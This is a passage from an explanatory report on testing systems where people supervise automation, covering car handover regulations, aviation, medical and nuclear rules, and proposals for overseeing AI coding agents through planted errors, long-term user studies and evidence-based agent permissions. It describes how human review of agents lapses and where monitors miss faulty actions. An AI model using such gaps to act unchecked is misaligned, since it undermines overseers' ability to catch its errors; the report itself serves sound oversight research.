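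The regulation has no separate pass mark for the handover, so testers derive the pass and fail criteria from its requirements. A tester can sit in the driver's seat, ignore the request to take over and time the car's response. The car fails if the warning has not escalated within four seconds of the request, if the car begins its ordinary stop less than ten seconds after the request, or if it lets the tester switch the feature on again without restarting the engine. The approval authority chooses details such as the speed and records them so that others can repeat the test. Testers may also deliberately create faults to check whether the car requests a handover.

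The car must also check continuously that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it has not, it must warn her, and if she does not react, it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

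If a driver fell asleep and the car used all the time allowed at each stage, it would issue the request after 45 seconds and would not begin to stop until at least 55 seconds had passed. At full speed, it would have travelled nearly two kilometres by then. This delay is tolerable only because the car is supposed to drive competently in the meantime, which the car in the Tempe crash failed to do.

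### What the handover test leaves out

These checks almost entirely test the car. Testers do not have to recruit ordinary drivers and show that a certain share of them take over safely. The regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but it relies on the ten-second minimum instead of requiring testers to measure how much time people need.

Its drafters could manage without that measurement because the car stops if nobody responds. But stopping doesn't protect against a driver who responds badly. She may grip the wheel and look at the road before she understands which lane is closed, and the car gives her control once it confirms where she is looking.

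A gradual change is even harder to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver glances up regularly in her first month and takes over within four seconds of a request. A year later she watches films on every trip, needs nine seconds to take over, and then steers less well. Both times are below ten seconds, so the car never has to stop itself. Her formal role hasn't changed either, because she counted as "available" in both cases.

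The driver has broken no rule, because the feature is meant to let her stop watching the road. But she has become less ready to drive, and the handover still depends on that readiness. An approval test with a new car and a professional tester cannot show this decline, however precisely the tester measures the warnings.

The regulation requires cars to have a data recorder from which investigators can determine how the driver and the system interacted. These records could provide some of the missing evidence, such as whether drivers take longer to respond as they gain experience. But manufacturers must monitor cars in use mainly for incidents, collisions and gaps in safety, and a slow takeover that ends well may not count as any of these.

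### Rules for drivers who must keep watching

Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, deals with the opposite case, in which the driver remains responsible at all times and the problem is to keep her supervising. Its introduction describes a role shift in unusually direct terms: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it and supervise it less over time.

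The car must therefore monitor her hands and her eyes. In the original 2024 text, these limits apply above 10 km/h:

- **Hands:** The car must ask her to hold the wheel after five seconds with her hands off it, or after ten if it can confirm that she is watching the road. It must escalate the request within another ten seconds.
- **Eyes:** It must ask her to look back after she has looked away for five seconds, and escalate within another three. Five seconds after that, it must tell her to take direct control.

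If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop itself within ten seconds of the first escalated warning. For a driver who keeps looking away, this happens after 18 seconds, which is shorter than the Tempe operator's longest look away from the road.

The drafters also expected drivers to learn how to satisfy the sensor. A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after 0.2 seconds, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96 percent of the time looking away without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with such repeated short glances but lets them choose how, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road. Manufacturers must also lock a driver out of the system for the rest of the trip if the car has begun to stop itself more than once because of prolonged inattention.

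This does test whether the driver is doing her part, and it runs on every trip, long after approval. But the regulation acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, similarly objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can face the road without being ready to act.

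The reporting rules are weaker than the monitoring. At least once a year, manufacturers must report the distance driven with the system on and the number of times it began to stop the car because the driver was unavailable. They do not have to report the earlier warnings. A regulator who received counts of only the most serious events could be misled if drivers had learned to keep reminders from escalating, as they did in the IIHS trial with the Tesla.

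Regulators can also shift roles by amending the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. A larger revision would also allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party still sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026.

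That reply does not answer the question. Each extension leaves the driver with less to do but the same duty to supervise, so the obvious evidence to collect first would be data on how drivers supervised the previous version.

### Who answers for the driving

Regulation 171 keeps the driver responsible at all times, but Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shifts responsibility away from the driver in vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is engaged, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The definition of a user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law.

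An "authorised self-driving entity" takes over responsibility for how the vehicle drives, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The user-in-charge keeps other duties. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British transport safety group PACTS, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control when the vehicle signals them to.

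Her immunity ends if the vehicle has properly issued a transition demand and the transition period has run out. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), also covers the case where the vehicle creates a danger and she takes over just before the collision. She remains protected for what the vehicle did, unless her own driving after the takeover falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

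This reverses what happened after the Tempe crash, when only the operator faced a criminal charge. It also makes checking less legitimate, because another party has agreed to take responsibility for the result. That party has a reason to find out how well handovers work.

But the law assigns responsibility based on formal events, which may not match what the person can do. A driver who looks up from a film six seconds into a request to take over is still immune. When the transition period ends, she may become liable, whether or not she has understood the road ahead. The arrangement is fair only if the period is long enough for drivers who have grown used to the system over months, and the UN handover test does not measure that.

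39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must also specify how the user turns the self-driving feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself. Outside those locations and circumstances, the user is an ordinary driver.

### Aircraft: levels that include changing roles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its own AI levels in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At level 1, AI assists a person by improving the information she receives or supporting her decisions. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, and level 3 is advanced automation, in which the AI acts with little or no human supervision.

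EASA divides level 2 by how the person and the AI share work. In "cooperation" (level 2A), the AI helps a person reach her goal and follows a division of tasks that its designers fixed in advance. In "collaboration" (level 2B), the person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can reallocate tasks in real time. J3016 has no equivalent, since its levels define who drives but not how the person and the system might renegotiate that. EASA's scheme makes changing roles part of what an applicant must declare.

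Applicants have to provide more evidence at higher levels. Every applicant has to describe the intended operation, assess safety, and show that the training data and the model are adequate, in a level of detail that depends on the risk. For teaming, applicants also have to meet objectives about the interaction, such as whether the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation and how they recover from each other's errors. The 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2, so it leaves open what evidence level 3 would need. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a first proposal for formal specifications.

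The concept paper also asks applicants to assess whether the AI could erode users' skills and to counter that with training. This is more forward-looking than the car rules, but the assessment happens before approval, and a pilot who later accepts every suggestion without thought would still count as working with a level 1 assistant.

### Medical devices: new users and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer than car regulators to testing people. Its 2016 guidance on human factors asks makers to validate a device with participants who represent its real users. These participants use the final design under realistic conditions and perform every "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group.

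Rejecting a wrong result from an AI that reads scans could count as a critical task, so a maker could plant errors in the validation test and see who notices them. A test with 15 people can reveal common design problems, but it is too small to measure how often clinicians miss errors. If one clinician in ten would miss a certain kind of error, there is about a 21 percent chance that all 15 would catch it.

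The FDA also accounts for forgetting by advising a gap between training and testing, from an hour in simple cases to a day or more where forgetting could be dangerous. A different problem is that a clinician who has seen the AI succeed for a year may remember her training perfectly but no longer act on it.

The FDA's other relevant tool is the predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the software changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

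This works well for frequent updates, which were one reason older test phases fit AI badly. It does not cover a clinician who starts checking the software's results less, because the device itself has not changed. If an update improves the model and users respond by reading its results less carefully, the maker would detect this only if the plan included tests of how clinicians and the AI perform together.

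So neither tool covers gradual change, but the FDA has at least begun to ask about it. In September 2025, it sought public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and its questions included how people interact with them.

### Nuclear plants: checking that a validation still holds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has considered adaptive automation for longer than most regulators. In a 2010 report for the NRC, John O'Hara and James Higgins of Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed how control rooms should present automation to operators. They treated flexible allocation, where tasks move between crew and machine, as one feature reviewers should examine. The NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room designs, revised in 2020, draw on this work. The aim is for operators to always know what the automation is doing and whether it or the crew has control.

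The NRC's guidance for reviewing a plant's whole human factors programme, last revised in 2012, is more useful for gradual change. Before a new control room enters service, crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, and some of the measures have pass or fail criteria. The guidance warns against using crews the plant picked for being especially good, or people who helped with the design.

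It then calls for the plant to monitor human performance after operation starts, to give assurance that the validation's conclusions continue to hold. The car, aviation and medical documents mostly lack such monitoring. Reviewers expect the plant to watch for trends and concentrate on the actions that matter most for safety. Because real emergencies are rare, the plant can use results from simulator training.

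This guidance comes closest to a rule against outdated test results. If crews took longer each year to notice that an automatic controller had failed, a plant that followed the guidance should find out, even if the crews' written role had not changed. But the trend would appear only if the training scenarios included automation failures. Crews may also check more carefully in a simulator than on a quiet night in the real control room.

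### What could carry over to AI agents

The safe default in Regulation 157 would be the easiest part to apply to AI agents. An agent that needs a decision could say so, wait, and stop in a safe state if nobody answers. Stopping safely is often easier for software than for a car, because pausing a program usually only causes a delay, although an agent halfway through moving a database would first have to finish or undo that step. Testers could check the default as they do for the car, by not answering. This test would cover an absent user, but not one who answers "yes" without reading the request.

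The ten-second handover time would not transfer to AI agents, because it depends on every handover returning the same task, on one kind of road, to a licensed driver. A programmer might need half an hour to understand what an agent has done after two hours of changing unfamiliar files, but only a few seconds to review a proposed rename. Testers can also derive pass criteria for a lane-keeping system at any combination of speed, curve and traffic within its limits, but nobody can list such criteria for an agent that accepts any instruction.

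Driver monitoring would only partly carry over to programmers who supervise AI systems. A driver has to look at the road to notice almost any hazard, so her gaze is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that she is supervising. Gaze is a much weaker sign for a programmer, who can stare at an approval request while the evidence of a mistake is in a file she has not opened.

Britain's transfer of responsibility and the FDA's change plans both rely on a written boundary, whether a list of circumstances or an intended use. "Programming" is too broad to serve as one, but an employer could draw narrower boundaries within it. It might decide that nobody has to check an agent's work in a test folder, that the team's manager answers for errors there, and that a named person must approve anything that involves customer data. Each time the employer expanded the work that needs no checking, it would have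 a recorded role shift that it could test.

The NRC's principle that someone should keep checking whether the validation still holds does not depend on the task being narrow, but its method does. A nuclear plant has a small number of licensed operators who must return to the simulator regularly. Users of coding agents need no licence, have no simulator and may never have taken part in a validation that later results could be compared with.

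Car regulators have had to loosen their tests as automated driving has taken on a wider task. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which cover far more than staying in a motorway lane. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures and on a safety case, a type of assurance case, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. General-purpose agents have an even wider task, so an exact test like Regulation 157's is more likely to suit a single, well-defined handover within an agent's work than the agent as a whole.

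## Proposed ways to test a system whose roles change

Testers can already measure how people's checking of an AI system changes, though no standard requires it. They can compare several ways of dividing work between people and the system, follow the same users for months, plant errors for them to find, and monitor the system after release. Some researchers would also use this evidence to decide what an agent may do.

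### Comparing several allocations

In this method, testers keep the AI system and the tasks the same and change only how people take part. With a coding agent, people might approve every action in one condition, approve only the agent's plans in another, and watch and interrupt in a third. The testers report each result separately. Testing every combination would take tens of thousands of trials, so they might test only the division of roles described in the design documents, the one users are most likely to drift into, and the agent working alone.

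The main evidence for this method is the minefield simulation described earlier, from *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025). Changing only how the person was integrated, with technical performance held constant, significantly changed the results, measured mainly as travel time and explosives hit. Results for arrangements that combined people and AI did not always fall between those for AI alone and people alone, so testing only those two would not show the range of possible results. Enlarging the map also changed how some arrangements compared with others, even when the density of explosives stayed the same.

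Statistical significance means little in a simulation, because researchers can run it until even tiny differences become significant. The size of the differences is more informative. The slides *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, which cover an earlier, simpler version, give these averages.

| Arrangement | Travel time | Mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
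| AI with a human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| People alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

In that version, the AI took one minute to judge a stretch of road and an expert took 30. The approver spent five minutes checking the AI's confidence and sent the expert any judgement no better than a coin toss. The same slides also give 137 minutes for people alone, so the order of the three arrangements is more reliable than the exact times.

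The 2025 version adds a rule for trust. The simulated approver accepts the AI's judgement only if the AI's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold falls with each correct AI decision and rises by 20 percent after the vehicle meets an explosive. As an invented example, suppose the threshold starts at 80 percent and falls by one point with each correct decision. After 20 correct decisions, it is 60 percent. An explosive then raises it to 72 percent, and 12 more correct decisions bring it back to 60.

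This rule produces a role shift within a single run, because the approver accepts more and more doubtful judgements. But the simulated approver learns of every mine on the vehicle's route, whereas a programmer may never hear about an error she let through. No people took part, and Singh and Szajnfarber chose the rule rather than estimating it from behaviour. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust and recommends testing explicitly for this sensitivity. It presents the simulation as an inexpensive way to choose which arrangements to test with people, and the evidence supports about that much.

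A comparison of real AI systems also shows that testing an AI alone can miss how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, a difference of 96 reviews over 1,000 tasks.

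*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), proposes a procedure called "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the pass mark, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to pass. Nobody has tested the procedure, and it does not measure how much involvement users will provide after six months.

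### Following the same users for months

Testers can measure the same people in their first weeks and again much later. The study may need to run for months, because Anthropic found auto-approval still rising as users approached 750 sessions. Someone who starts five sessions every working day needs 30 weeks to reach that number.

The agent will probably change during those weeks, so testers also need a second group who start later. If one group starts in January and the other in July, both use the same version of the agent in July, but only the first has six months' experience. If the experienced group then catches fewer errors, the difference cannot be due to a new version of the agent. Testers should also keep measuring people who give up on the agent, to avoid the selection problem seen in the driving trials.

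Repeated testing can change behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed two rounds of programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 27.8 percent of these mistakes in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing their results from the first. One said that seeing the results made them suspect a trap. Testers who want to know how people normally behave should therefore withhold individual results until the trial ends.

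Testers also need to look at more than whether people approve an agent's actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue through later verification. Someone who approves every action may have restricted the agent's access beforehand, which a count of approvals would miss.

None of these studies both followed users for months and counted missed errors. *Looks Fine to Me* calls for longitudinal research, but its own trial took place in a single session.

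### Planting errors

Real errors are rare and hard to identify, so testers can insert known errors and count how many of them users catch. If the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, testers can also use the count to estimate how many real errors users miss. Suppose users catch 60 percent of the planted errors and 12 real ones in the same month. The agent probably made about 20 real errors, and users missed about eight of them.

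*Looks Fine to Me* shows that the method works with coding agents but can mislead. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. If testers happened to use easier defects in the second half of a trial, declining attention could look like improvement. They should try the defects out on other people first and spread easy and hard ones evenly across the trial.

The study also suggests that tests should count the defects people fix, rather than rely on how often they check or how confident they feel. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 cases, but fixed the defect in only 28. Many reran the supplied example or told the agent to check its own work, which could not expose the mistake. Of the misses with a confidence rating, 79 percent were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem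 with a new review screen, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but testers should still space out planted errors, because finding one may put people on guard for the next.

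Planting too many errors has the same effect. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions in this study were wrong, far more than most users would tolerate at work. A planted error must also do no harm if nobody catches it. This is easy to arrange for a database command that software can intercept, but harder for a subtle flaw in a product about to ship.

### Monitoring after release

After a trial, an organisation can record the conditions the result depends on, such as how much people reviewed and what share of errors they caught, and set limits beyond which it will test again. Some measures are easy enough to collect continuously, including the share of actions on auto-approve and how long users take to answer requests. If these shift, the organisation can run a new round of planted errors, which gives firmer evidence than the measures alone.

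In *Should you Rely on That AI?*, its report on a 2021 workshop, the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS recommended testing systems throughout their lives and collecting data in the background to avoid disturbing operators. Anthropic also calls for monitoring after release, because testing beforehand cannot reveal many of the patterns in its records. But Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests on its public interface into sessions, so companies that build their own agents on that interface would have to keep session records themselves.

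The limits need to account for false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, a company has a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. With a 1 percent chance per check, this falls to 11 percent. Managers who have paid for several needless retests may start to ignore the alarms.

The choice of triggers also matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate when the agent's specifications or operating environment changed. As with the Pentagon's manual, it is unclear whether this rule would apply when a user stops reading requests.

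These are recommendations. None of these sources reports a trial in which a limit on users' checking triggered a retest, so nobody knows how well such limits work.

### Permissions that depend on evidence

A programmer usually gives an agent more freedom because it seems to be doing well. Three proposals from 2026 would instead require specific evidence.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. It starts by observing, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, promotion requires a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If software can score the outputs, enough of them must also reach a minimum quality. A person must then authorise the promotion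 on the record. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or the inputs too unfamiliar.

The scheme has the same weakness as an approval log, because a less careful reviewer makes the agent look better. Suppose an agent errs in 10 percent of its outputs and the reviewer corrects nine in ten of those errors, so she corrects 9 percent of all outputs. Three batches later she corrects only two in ten errors, and the correction rate falls to 2 percent. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend "periodic seeded checks", which use planted errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. If she also catches 20 percent of the planted errors, dividing the 2 percent correction rate by 0.2 gives the agent's true error rate of 10 percent.

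Another flaw in the promotion formula is that it requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes "runtime assurance contracts", which decide whether an agent may take each consequential action. Several mandatory checks must all pass. For example, the information behind the action must be up to date, and if the action needs human review, a qualified person must have time to do it. If any check fails or has no result, a high score elsewhere cannot compensate, and the agent must try again, hand over to another component or a person, wait, or stop.

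Zabolotnii compared this with a published example in which software adds up three weighted warning signs and refuses an action if the total reaches 0.6. The largest weight is 0.45, so no single sign can trigger a refusal. On constructed coding cases, this rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. The mandatory checks blocked all 63, but so did the scoring rule after Zabolotnii tuned it so that any one sign triggered a refusal. The benefit therefore comes from preventing good scores from cancelling out a warning, which a scoring rule can also do.

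Neither rule can act on a problem that its detectors miss. When another company's AI model wrote new test cases without seeing the checks, 35 of 79 faulty actions went undetected. Zabolotnii attributed some of these misses to the test setup or to faults the detectors were not meant to cover, which left 16 undetected out of 62.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. A successful test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. In a simulation of this case, the software cut the agent's maximum order from \$10,000 to \$1,000 and allowed it only to propose practice trades. The software restored the agent's authority when conditions returned to normal, but could never raise it above a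 ceiling set by a person. It also rejects any action that it approved before the agent's authority changed.

| Proposal | What expands authority | What withdraws it | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | Low and falling corrections on one skill, adequate quality scores and human authorisation | Frequent corrections or unfamiliar inputs | 40 to 60 prompts per condition, scored by an AI judge |
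| Runtime assurance contracts | Every mandatory check passes for the action | Any check fails or has no result | Constructed cases and episodes labelled by AI |
| Assurance-conditioned authorisation | Enough evidence applies to current conditions | Supporting evidence expires or stops applying | Scripted scenarios in simulated trading |

None of the three was tested on real users. The Digital Apprentice pilot measured output quality rather than whether promotions were justified, and Shajari did not demonstrate step-by-step expansion from a low starting level.

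The last two proposals could still be adapted to lapses in checking. A runtime contract checks whether a reviewer is available, but not whether she reads what she is reviewing. An employer could add a check that passes only if her team has recently caught enough planted errors. Under the contract's rules, an overdue result would count as unknown and block the action. In Shajari's terms, the original test result would remain valid but stop applying once people no longer checked as they did in the test. Both adaptations require someone to measure how people are checking.

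### Whether to require particular forms of oversight

Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to mandate specific interaction patterns. It says requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the test should be whether people can monitor effectively and intervene. As an alternative, it offers Plan Mode, which lets users review the whole plan first and still interrupt later.

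Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells Claude Code and required approvals would make the product slower to use. Its evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. But the argument fits independent findings that people stop reading approval requests, so the commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

One argument for fixed requirements is that the alternatives have limits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions to test. People therefore need to assess an agent's actions while it works, and assess irreversible actions before it takes them.

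A fixed requirement is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company requires approval before an agent deletes customer data. Being "in a position to intervene" is a vaguer standard. A company could claim that a stop button meets it, but the Uber operator in Tempe had a brake and was not watching the road. It may be too early to say that approvals work, but it is also too early to let vendors remove them and test the effects on their customers.

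A fixed requirement does not have to cover every action, either. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends "structured intervention points and enforced review cycles" for military systems that people supervise. Anthropic's objection to approving everything is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few irreversible actions, where a pause does little harm compared with a mistake.

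Even under a narrow rule, people can approve actions without checking them, as when most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The sensible compromise is to require approval before serious irreversible actions and to make companies plant errors to show that reviewers catch them. This evidence, which European law does not yet require, would also let an inspector check Anthropic's preferred test.

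### A worked test plan for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants its programmers to use an agent that edits an online shop's code and can change the customer database. The figures in this plan are illustrative.

**Users.** Eighty of the company's programmers take part during their normal work. Forty start in week 1 and forty in week 27. Both groups have the same mix of skill, because advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. Everyone agrees beforehand to receive planted errors, without knowing when the errors will come.

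The trial lasts 30 weeks. For the first four weeks, half of the first group approve every action, while the other half approve only plans and irreversible actions. The two halves then swap for four weeks. The company chooses one of these role allocations for release, and from week 9 the first group can change their settings as ordinary users would. In weeks 27 to 30, testers measure the first group again, alongside the second group, who start with the released allocation.

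**Planted errors.** Each programmer receives four planted errors in each four-week measurement period: two silent defects in code and two dangerous database commands. At 100 sessions of about 40 actions each, that is one planted error per 1,000 actions, too few to make the agent seem much worse. Software blocks the commands from running, and a tester outside the team removes any remaining defects before the code reaches customers.

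Testers count a command as stopped if the programmer refuses or interrupts it, and a defect as caught if she corrects it before the code is merged into the shared version. In each period, independent reviewers also inspect 2,000 randomly chosen actions as the agent proposed them, to estimate its error rate. This takes about 67 hours at two minutes per action. Testers multiply that error rate by the share of planted defects that programmers miss to estimate the rate of uncaught errors. They also log approval times and settings, any correct actions that programmers reject, and faults that customers report later.

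**Results that trigger a retest.** The company sets two limits before the trial. It will retest if the uncaught error rate rises above 0.4 percent, or if a group of forty programmers stops fewer than 56 of its 80 dangerous commands. If programmers still stop 80 percent of such commands on average, the second limit has only about a 1 percent chance of triggering a needless retest. If that share has fallen to 60 percent, the chance of a retest is about 95 percent. These figures assume independent results, so they are slightly optimistic when the same person provides two of them.

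The allocation chosen for release must meet the same limits at the start. It may well fail on dangerous commands, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused one. If it does, the company should block those commands automatically or restrict the agent's access instead of relying on approval.

The table shows how the first limit would apply in weeks 27 to 30, after an initial uncaught error rate of 0.2 percent.

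| Experienced group | Agent's error rate | Defects caught | Uncaught error rate | Retest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same checking | 1% | 80% | 0.20% | No |
| Same agent, less checking | 1% | 45% | 0.55% | Yes |
| Better agent, less checking | 0.3% | 45% | 0.17% | No |

If the new group still catches 80 percent of errors while the experienced group catches 45 percent, experience with the agent probably caused the drop. If both groups catch 45 percent, the agent's remaining errors may have become harder to spot, or something else at the company may have changed.

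When either limit triggers a retest, the agent immediately loses permission to act alone on the affected kind of task. The company then repeats the comparison of allocations with experienced users, and a named manager must approve any return to wider permissions. After release, the company repeats the four-week measurement every six months, or sooner if the median approval time halves, the share of sessions on auto-approve rises by 20 percentage points, or the vendor changes the model or the default settings.

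A company with ten programmers would need 16 weeks to collect as many results as forty programmers provide in four weeks, and the agent might change in that time. The company would do better to pool its results with similar companies, or ask the vendor to run the trial and let an outside tester choose the planted errors.
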